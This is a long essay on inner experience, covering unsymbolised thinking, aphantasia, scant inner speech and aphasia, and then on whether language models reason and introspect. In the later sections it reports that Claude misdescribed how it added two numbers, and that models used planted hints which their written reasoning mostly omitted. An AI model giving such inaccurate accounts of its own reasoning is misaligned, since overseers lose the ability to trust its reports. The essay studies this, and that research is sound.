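Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, has spent decades collecting reports of what people experience at random moments. Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013) explain the method in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*. A participant carries a beeper that sounds at random during an ordinary day, and each time she notes what she was experiencing just before the beep. After about six beeps, the researchers interview her within 24 hours, and they repeat the process on several more days. They ask only about those moments and discourage generalisations such as "I always think in words".

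Participants often report what Hurlburt calls *unsymbolised thinking*, a definite thought without words, images or any other symbols. A woman whom Hurlburt and Akhter call Abigail was wondering whether her friend Julio would pick her up in his car or his truck. She was sure she was wondering this, but she had no words for it in mind and no picture of Julio or either vehicle. Another participant, Evelyn, was wondering whether one internet provider was cheaper than another, and in the interview she worded this thought four different ways. People who report inner speech soon become confident about the exact words, so her changing wording is some evidence that she wasn't remembering a sentence.

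Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) used the method with 30 students. Unsymbolised thinking occurred in 22% of the samples, inner speech in about a quarter and visual images in about a third. A sample could contain more than one of these. The frequency of unsymbolised thinking varied widely, from none in eight students to 80% of samples in one.

These figures are much lower than people's own estimates of how often they talk to themselves. In *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report*, Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues (2019) gave a questionnaire to 260 students, whose answers put inner speech at 68% of the time and visual images at 66%. *What goes on in the resting-state?* describes a woman called Jane who expected to find words in 90 or 95% of her experience. Sampling found them in 14% of her everyday experience and in 25% when she was in a brain scanner, even counting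 mere hints of words.

### Schwitzgebel's doubts

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that the interviews reveal as much as Hurlburt thinks. In their book *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), the two men interviewed a woman about her beeped moments and argued over how much of what she said to believe. Schwitzgebel worries that people forget details before the interview, fill the gaps with their own theories of the mind, and pick up hints from the interviewer. He also points out that in the 1950s most Americans said they dreamed in black and white, whereas most people now say they dream in colour. Films seem more likely to have changed what people assumed about their dreams than the dreams themselves.

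Jane's case supports Schwitzgebel whichever of her reports is right. Either the sampling was accurate and she had been badly wrong about something she had experienced every waking day, or it was inaccurate and careful training had produced false reports.

The interviews probably account for much of the low figure for inner speech. *Inner Speech*, a 2015 review by Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, mentions an early study in which students filled in a short questionnaire after each random beep. They reported an inner monologue in about three-quarters of samples. That study also used beeps, so beeps alone don't explain the low figure. Hurlburt thinks untrained people say "I was saying to myself" out of habit and drop the phrase once they learn to observe more carefully. A sceptic can say they drop it because the interviewer keeps asking for the exact words. Hurlburt and Akhter admit they may have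 led some participants, and call for studies by independent researchers.

Checking reports against behaviour would help, but the results so far are mixed. When Schwitzgebel interrupted people as they read, they reported inner speech in 53 to 65% of samples, depending on the kind of passage. These reports had little or no relation to how well people did on tests that seemed to require the same abilities. The reports could still be true, since someone may hear every word she reads in her head without doing better on the tests.

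### Whether thoughts have a feel of their own

If Abigail's report is accurate, her thought was conscious although it had no words or images. Some philosophers would say it had a feel of its own, as a taste or a pain does. Others think that everything we feel when we think is sensory or emotional.

David Pitt argued in 2004 that thought has a distinctive feel. The woman at the window can tell, without any evidence, that she is thinking that her bus is late and not that it is early. Pitt holds that she can do this only if the two thoughts feel different to her, much as she can tell salt from sugar only because they taste different. He also gives the example of the word "buffalo" repeated seven times. It sounds like nonsense until we learn that "to buffalo" means to bully, and that the string means that bison bullied by other bison in turn bully bison that other bison bully. The sounds stay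 the same, but the experience of hearing them changes, and Pitt attributes this change to the thought.

The argument about the bus assumes that people identify their thoughts by how they seem, as a spectator identifies what is on a screen. Shoemaker held that, for a rational person, having a belief already involves knowing about it. Anyone who agrees with him can reject that assumption. The buffalo sentence is better evidence, because nearly everyone notices a change. But it faces the same objection as Strawson's example of the two men listening to the news in French. As Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet argued in 2011, once we understand the sentence, we group the words differently, perhaps picture some bison, and feel relieved or amused. To show that thought adds anything more, Pitt would need a case in which all of this stayed the same and only the thought changed.

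Hurlburt and Akhter don't present unsymbolised thinking as such a case, because the understanding that Pitt describes accompanies words and Abigail's thought had none. Their closest ally is the philosopher Charles Siewert, who describes a complicated thought that struck him as he walked across a restaurant to pay the bill. He thought that working on a book had made him see examples of its topic everywhere, just as becoming a parent had made him see babies everywhere. He says that the thought came in a couple of moments and without words. William Robinson replied that his own experiences of this kind consisted of a few key words, perhaps a vague diagram, and a feeling of satisfaction. Titchener made the same reply to the Würzburgers, and introspection is no better at settling this dispute than it was at settling theirs.

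Carruthers had a different explanation for reports like Abigail's. In 1996 he accepted that people often think without words or images, but denied that such thoughts are conscious. His example was one of Hurlburt's participants, Diane, who was looking at a box of breakfast cereal when the beeper sounded. She reported wondering, without words, whether to buy it, and thinking that she rarely ate breakfast and that the cereal was expensive. Carruthers pointed out that anyone who knew her habits and saw her looking at the price could have guessed as much, and he thought she had unknowingly made the same guess about herself.

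Hurlburt and Akhter answer that this argument would also count against reports of inner speech and images. They also ask why Diane would guess something so strange. Many participants believe thinking without words is impossible, and some are visibly uncomfortable when they report it. If participants were making up a plausible story, they would surely say they had been talking to themselves.

This is a good reply to the idea that people invent the *absence* of words. But Carruthers can say that Diane inferred only what she was thinking about, and that when the interviewer asked about words, she searched her memory, found none and honestly said so. On this account, an inferred thought would seem to have no words or images because the person never experienced it. So the discomfort is evidence that participants are sincere when they say they found no words, but it doesn't show that they observed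 a thought.

Either view is a problem for the theatre picture. If Hurlburt is right, Diane consciously thought about the cereal without mental images or inner speech. Any thinking she did about it was unconscious if Carruthers is right about how such thoughts work. A defender of the theatre picture would have to say that she hadn't been thinking about the cereal at all, or that she had images or words in mind and didn't notice them.

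### People without mental pictures

Some people say they never have mental pictures. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton asked people how clearly they could picture that morning's breakfast table and concluded that some could not visualise, as *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* recounts. The neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named this condition *aphantasia* in 2015. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* estimates that it affects about 4% of people.

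People with aphantasia can do many tasks that seem to require a mental picture. In a mental rotation test, people see two drawings of solid shapes and decide whether they show the same shape from different angles. Most people take longer the further apart the angles are, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. In 2010 Zeman's group described MX, a retired surveyor who had suddenly lost his imagery. He still answered accurately, but his response times didn't show the usual pattern. Lachlan Kay, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson reported in 2024 that people with aphantasia were slower at mental rotation than other people but made fewer mistakes. Keogh, Pearson and Marcus Wicken had earlier found that people with aphantasia remember visual details over short periods as accurately as others, apparently by using different strategies.

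Lacking imagery does affect people with aphantasia in other ways. Dawes, Keogh and colleagues (2020), in *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, found that they describe their memories of their own lives and the futures they imagine as less vivid than other people do. Frightening stories affect them less than they affect other people, but frightening pictures affect them no less. Monzel, Keidel and Reuter (2021), in *Imagine, and you will find*, found that imagery didn't guide their attention when they searched for something. Yet they don't report trouble understanding what they read or hear, which would be odd if understanding a sentence consisted of picturing what it describes.

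In 2022, Kay and colleagues tested whether people with aphantasia do have mental images but describe them differently or fail to notice them. They measured people's pupils, which shrink in bright light. Most people's pupils also shrink slightly when they imagine something bright. The researchers found no sign of the response to imagined brightness in people with aphantasia, although their pupils reacted normally to real light. Few people know that imagining brightness affects their pupils, so a habit of describing images differently can't easily explain the result.

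*Working memory signals in early visual cortex* reports an experiment in which people remembered an image for a short time while researchers recorded activity in the parts of the cortex that first receive signals from the eyes. The researchers could reconstruct the image just as accurately for people with weak mental imagery as for people with strong imagery. In both groups, the recordings also reflected how precisely people remembered the image, and this seemed to hold even for people with no imagery at all.

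In 2025, Pearson, Ming Meng and colleagues reported that they could also use activity in early visual cortex to tell which pattern people with aphantasia were trying to imagine. This activity differed from the activity when they saw the pattern, and the difference was larger than in other people. People with aphantasia may have the information needed for an image, but in a form that doesn't produce the experience of one.

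By contrast, another recent paper, *The heart's eye*, found little or no activity in visual areas when people with aphantasia tried to imagine a romantic scene, and their heart rates barely changed. The two sets of findings may be compatible. A brain area's pattern of activity can carry information even when the area is only slightly active overall, and holding a simple image in memory for a few seconds is a different task from imagining a whole evening.

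Given the decoding studies, we can't safely say that people with aphantasia think without any image-like *representation*. Their visual cortex may do much of what other people's does, and they may use the results. But the inner screen view requires an image that someone experiences. A computer can measure the distance between two trees in a photograph with its monitor switched off, and people with aphantasia may rotate shapes in roughly the same way, without experiencing an image.

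### People with little inner speech

Inner speech seems even closer to thought than mental images do, and some psychologists have assumed that everyone has it constantly. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, tested people who say they have little. From 1,037 questionnaire respondents, they selected 47 with high inner speech scores and 46 with low scores, and gave both groups four tasks.

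In the memory task, people saw five words one at a time and typed them in order. In the rhyming task, they saw two pictures, such as a bone and a cone, and decided whether the names rhymed. In the switching task, they alternately added 3 to one number and subtracted 3 from the next, sometimes with no cue for which operation came next. In the last task, they decided whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical.

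| | More inner speech | Less inner speech | Related to inner speech? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar words recalled in the right place, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.69 | Yes |
| Rhymes with similar spelling, such as "bone" and "cone" | 92% | 84% | Yes |
| Rhymes with different spelling, such as "drawer" and "door" | 84% | 78% | Yes |
| Switching between adding and subtracting without a cue | 95% | 93% | No |
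| Comparing silhouettes | 95.6% | 95.5% | No |

The differences in memory and rhyming disappeared among people who said they had talked aloud during those tasks. This suggests that speech helped, and that it mattered little whether it was silent or aloud. When switching between tasks, people with little inner speech may have used substitutes for it. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some had tapped their index finger for one kind of problem and their middle finger for the other.

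The results give some support to the questionnaire, since people's answers predicted how well they did on tasks that should benefit from inner speech. They also count against the idea that all thinking depends on inner speech, because people who reported little of it showed no clear disadvantage in switching between sums, even though remembering which sum comes next had seemed a good example of a task that needs it. But the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences, so it might have missed a small one.

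Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name *anendophasia* for a lack of inner speech. In the commentary *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, Lind (2025) accepts that their findings are an original contribution but sees no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech completely. He has a point, since many people in the low-scoring group reported having some inner speech. They might have used it during the switching task, when nobody asked them about it.

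It is also possible that some people produce inner speech without experiencing its sound. Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez-Manrique have suggested that unsymbolised thinking is inner speech of this kind, and Nedergaard and Lupyan say that their data can't rule this out. The brain would prepare and use a sentence without the person being aware of it, just as it may do with images in aphantasia.

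### Reasoning after losing language

Strokes that damage the left side of the brain can cause *aphasia*, a loss of the ability to use or understand language. Some people with severe aphasia can still reason well. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man who could no longer understand or produce grammatical sentences but could still work out what might have caused an event and what someone with false information would believe.

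Varley and colleagues later tested three men with severe aphasia on arithmetic. The men struggled with sentences whose meaning depends on word order, such as who chased whom. But they could solve subtractions in which order also matters, such as 12 − 5 and 5 − 12, and sums with brackets. If they had been solving these problems by talking to themselves in sentences, the damage to their grammar should have affected their arithmetic too.

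These cases are better evidence than a questionnaire because they don't rely on the men's own reports of their difficulties with language. They don't show that people could reason this well if they had never learned a language, because all of these men had used one for decades before they fell ill. Aphasia also doesn't necessarily remove all inner speech. In *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, participants gave examples such as praying, singing to oneself and planning a conversation, and distinguished these from picturing an object without having the word for it. The man who reasoned about false beliefs still understood many single words, and he may have used some of them, or pictures, to keep track of the problem.

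A defender of the inner screen can make a similar reply about everyone in these studies. People with aphantasia might reason in words, and people with aphasia might reason in pictures, so perhaps thinking needs some display, but no particular kind. Nedergaard and Lupyan mention people who report little imagery or inner speech and say that they "think in concepts". These people and Hurlburt's participants are the best candidates for thinkers with no display at all, but the evidence for this comes mostly from introspection, which Schwitzgebel distrusts. There is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that thinking requires mental pictures, and against the claim that it requires sentences, than against the claim that it requires some display.

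None of these people shows that thinking can happen without any consciousness. The men with aphasia were awake and could see the sums in front of them, and people with aphantasia know which shapes they are comparing. Hurlburt and Akhter insist that an unsymbolised thought is itself conscious, and even describe it as appearing "before the footlights of consciousness". Abigail knew she was wondering about Julio's truck, although she had no picture of it and no words for it.

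## Whether language models can think without observing themselves

The people who reported little imagery or inner speech were all conscious and could say something about what they were thinking. Many people doubt that either is true of a language model such as Claude. If such a model can reason without either, then reasoning doesn't require introspective access to one's own thoughts.

Critics of language models usually argue that a model only processes text forward and never goes back over what it has done, so it can't introspect and therefore isn't thinking.

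Masley replies that the brain runs forward too, since every process in it is physical and so takes in earlier results and produces later ones. Human introspection must be another such process, producing an informed guess from whatever the rest of the brain passes to it. We shouldn't expect it to reveal every step, since a computer program can summarise what another program did without access to the underlying ones and zeros. Masley concludes that we can't tell whether a model can introspect just from the fact that its processing runs forward.

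This argument is about introspection, not experience. Masley doesn't think current AI is conscious, but he thinks a machine could be. Someone can hold that a model reasons but feels nothing, just as Block's imagined patient can reason from the fact that there is an X on the left without any visual experience of it. Under workspace theory, whether a model is conscious would depend on how widely it broadcasts information, which is a separate question from whether it can reason.

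### What a model can re-use

Masley's reply too quickly draws a conclusion about structure from the fact that everything physical runs forward in time. A process can run forward in time and still contain loops, as when a rumour comes back to the person who started it. In the brain, later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, which then respond differently. So the critics could accept the point about time and still object that a model has no such loops.

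They would be right about a single pass. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose the next token, it passes long lists of numbers up through a stack of layers. In a model with 60 layers, layer 40 works on what layer 39 produced and cannot change what layer 20 did earlier in the same pass.

But the model makes a new pass for each token it writes. That token enters the next pass at the first layer, so all 60 layers can use it. The model also stores numbers from each layer for earlier tokens, and a mechanism called attention lets layer 41 use what layer 40 produced for any of them. Layer 20 can't use layer 40's stored results, so the store is less flexible than the brain's two-way connections.

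Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a model using this store to plan a rhyme. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, write a second line to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, they found activity representing "rabbit" and "habit". The model ended the line with "rabbit", but when they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, it ended the line with "habit" instead. Their changes affected the rhyme only when made at the line break, so later passes must have drawn on what the model had stored there.

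A language model can go back to its earlier results, but this isn't the same as introspecting. A woman who carries a one while adding also uses an earlier result, and she doesn't have to think about her own thinking to do it.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a simplified copy of the model from components called features, which are easier to interpret than its neurons, and worked out which features influenced which. They found two routes running in parallel:

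| | Rough route | Last-digit route |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes from the numbers | One is near 36 and the other near 60 | One ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| What it produces | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The model answered 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got this, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced the sum again in this conversation and found the same features as before, not the method the model had described.

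The model's explanation of how it added was partly right, because it does look up 6 + 9, as many people do. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the rest was wrong because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to add in its head without such a guide and developed its own method.

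Other models also use unusual methods. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by combining positions on it. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, describes an addition module that solves several smaller problems at once. For 6 + 8, it separately finds the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5 and 10.

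Lindsey and colleagues say the tracing method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their simplified copy of the model misses part of what it does. But they could test the 6 + 9 feature directly, because the model also uses it outside explicit arithmetic problems. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number. When the model had to date a citation to volume 36, it predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, it predicted 1998.

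People make a similar mistake when they explain a choice by something that had no influence on it, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. The shoppers had still chosen stockings, so the model's false explanation doesn't show that it hadn't worked out the sum. But the comparison doesn't show that the model was thinking, since a pocket calculator that displayed "I carried the one" after every sum would also misdescribe its method. It also doesn't show that models know themselves as well as people do, since people can report a good deal of their thinking accurately when they think aloud.

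A model comes closest to thinking aloud when it writes out its working before it answers. Each written step feeds into the next pass, so the steps can be a real part of how it reaches the answer. Anthropic found this when a model had to calculate with the square root of 0.64. Its features represented the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. But when it needed the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned them in only a minority of cases.

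### Models that predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) applied a version of Nisbett and Wilson's test, which checks whether a subject's report is more accurate than an outsider's guess, to language models that are now old. They asked each model how it would respond to a prompt, such as what the second character of its answer would be.

Researchers first trained Llama 70B, a model from Meta, to predict its own behaviour. They then trained GPT-4o, a more capable model from OpenAI, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the researchers reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the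 other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the results.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model internally produces the answer it would give and then identifies its second character. If it would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", it answers "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. It would also make the success less impressive as introspection, since a woman who predicts that she would say "Paris" if asked for the capital of France may only be thinking about France.

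The models had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when someone asked "Are you sure?", a question closer to the causes of their behaviour. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made a stricter comparison and gave the models no special training. They used pairs of sentences that differed in a small detail that made one of them ungrammatical. The probabilities that a model assigns to the sentences show which it favours:

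*preference* = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

Song and colleagues also asked 21 models which sentence was better English. If a model has special access to its own preferences, its answers should match those preferences more closely than they match the preferences of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage. How closely one model's answers matched another's preferences depended on how similar the two models were.

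This is a hard test, because the models are so similar that a model's special access to itself could add little. But it exposes a weakness in the earlier experiment, where Llama and GPT-4o were so different that each might have predicted the other badly for reasons unrelated to introspection.

### Injected concepts

Researchers can also change what is happening inside a model and see whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models. To find a pattern of activity for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. The next step was to add this pattern, *v*, to the activity *h* in one layer, with a strength of α:

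*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Researchers told the model that they might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

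Most trials failed, some in strange ways. After an injection of "ocean", one reply denied that there was an injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted "bread" into a conversation as if the model had given that answer. Asked about it, Opus 4.1 replied that the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity before that point, it accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the model's reply must have depended on its stored activity. This is good evidence against the complaint that a model can't go back over what it has done.

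Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on Qwen and Llama, two large models whose inner workings are open to researchers. At the best layer, Qwen reported 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, counting only coherent replies. The 80 trials without an injection produced no false alarms. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

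Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models can detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people. Their results on control questions are a further reason for caution. At many layers, a model with an injected concept was just as likely to claim that another model had received one as to claim that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where this was rare, Qwen claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

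*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how detection works in Google's model Gemma. Some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that would produce the answer "no". Before Gemma had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, it reported an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. In a second model, OLMo, the ability to tell the difference appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

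Such models may also detect more than they report. When researchers removed the activity that leads Gemma to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The prompt also affects performance. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that giving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, although a similar document had helped a smaller Qwen model.

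Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which they left the model's activity unaltered but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Even when the models had a separate option for reporting manipulation through the prompt, they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

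But a prompt about an obsession may also put a model into an unusual state, so the model isn't plainly wrong to report one. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine inner monitor might not know where a state came from. They object more generally that a good success rate doesn't show that a model represents its states *as* its own. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold would detect injections reliably.

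Even if the models do introspect in these experiments, they could notice an unusual pattern without knowing how they reason, just as a woman can notice a ringing in her ears without knowing how she adds. The success rates may be out of date, since all these tests used models older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and Lindsey's most capable models did best. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, still describes the evidence for special access as mixed.

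### Zakharova's objection

Some philosophers say that a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that this describes only self-monitoring, which many systems do without introspecting. Block's laptop, which scans its own internal states, is an example. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) defends a stricter definition. As Singh and colleagues summarise it, a model introspects only if its reports about itself are more reliable than any an outsider could produce with equal or less computation.

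Zakharova thinks that introspection also requires a lasting subject, and that a language model doesn't have one. Each step of a conversation is processed separately, and different steps may run in different data centres. The model's use of "I" doesn't prove that there is a subject, just as a fictional character's diary doesn't prove that the character exists. This is a good reason not to take the "I" at face value, but it's less clear that introspection needs a lasting subject. A woman could notice a moment's pain even if she forgot it immediately, and a model's stored activity connects one step of a conversation to the next.

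Zakharova's other argument comes from Shoemaker. A woman who feels a headache can't be right that someone has a headache but wrong about who has it. According to Zakharova, a model can make this kind of mistake when it reports on itself, because its reports rest on public text that could equally support a judgment about another system. That is a fair objection to experiments in which a model could judge its own settings from what it has written. It doesn't apply to Lindsey's experiments, in which no text revealed the injection. But Lederman and Mahowald's control question supports Zakharova in a different way. If a model with an injected concept is just as likely to say that another model has received one, it can't tell from its internal signal whose state has changed.

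### Beliefs and reasoning

A model that can't introspect might still have beliefs and reason from them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine several theories of what makes an internal state represent something. Some require the state to carry information about what it represents or to be caused by it. Others require relations among the states to mirror relations among the things they represent, or require the state to have the function of representing those things. They argue that language models meet key conditions of each theory.

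But people with beliefs and desires are also disposed to act on them, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that language models are so disposed inconclusive, although some of it, particularly from games, is favourable. Song and colleagues found that the sentences models favoured and the sentences they called better English agreed at only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the two differ, it is hard to say which sentence the model believes is grammatical. People can be inconsistent too. A teacher might judge girls and boys to be equally good at physics but mark them differently. But a supposed belief explains less the more it depends on how someone asks about it.

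The AI researcher Murray Shanahan says that a chatbot plays a character. Zakharova explains that, on this view, we can describe the character as having beliefs and desires, but the model itself has none. This is plausible for a chatbot that claims to miss its family, but it works less well for reasoning, because a character in a novel can solve an equation only if the author can. Similarly, when Claude answers 95, something has to work out the sum, whatever character Claude is playing.

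Lindsey and colleagues provide a better example of reasoning than the sum. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity representing Dallas led to activity representing Texas, which combined with activity representing "capital" to produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So it wasn't just repeating a memorised sentence, although they also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could count this as an inference if built-in rules guided the transition. Boghossian would also ask whether the model took its premises to support its conclusion, which the experiment doesn't show.

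Such reasoning can produce remarkable results. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Anyone who argues that models don't reason because they don't observe themselves has to say how much self-observation reasoning requires. If a reasoner must observe how each step led to the next, many of the sums people do don't count as reasoning either. Claude Opus 4.1 may meet a weaker standard that requires only an occasional correct report about one's own state, but it would be odd to say that a program can reason because it sometimes detects a researcher tampering with it.

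Critics could say that models don't reason because they aren't conscious. Experiments on people give this some support, since they have found single unconscious steps of reasoning but no convincing unconscious chains of reasoning. But this limit may be specific to human brains, which seem to need consciousness to pass the result of one step to the next. A model can pass a result to the next step by writing it down.
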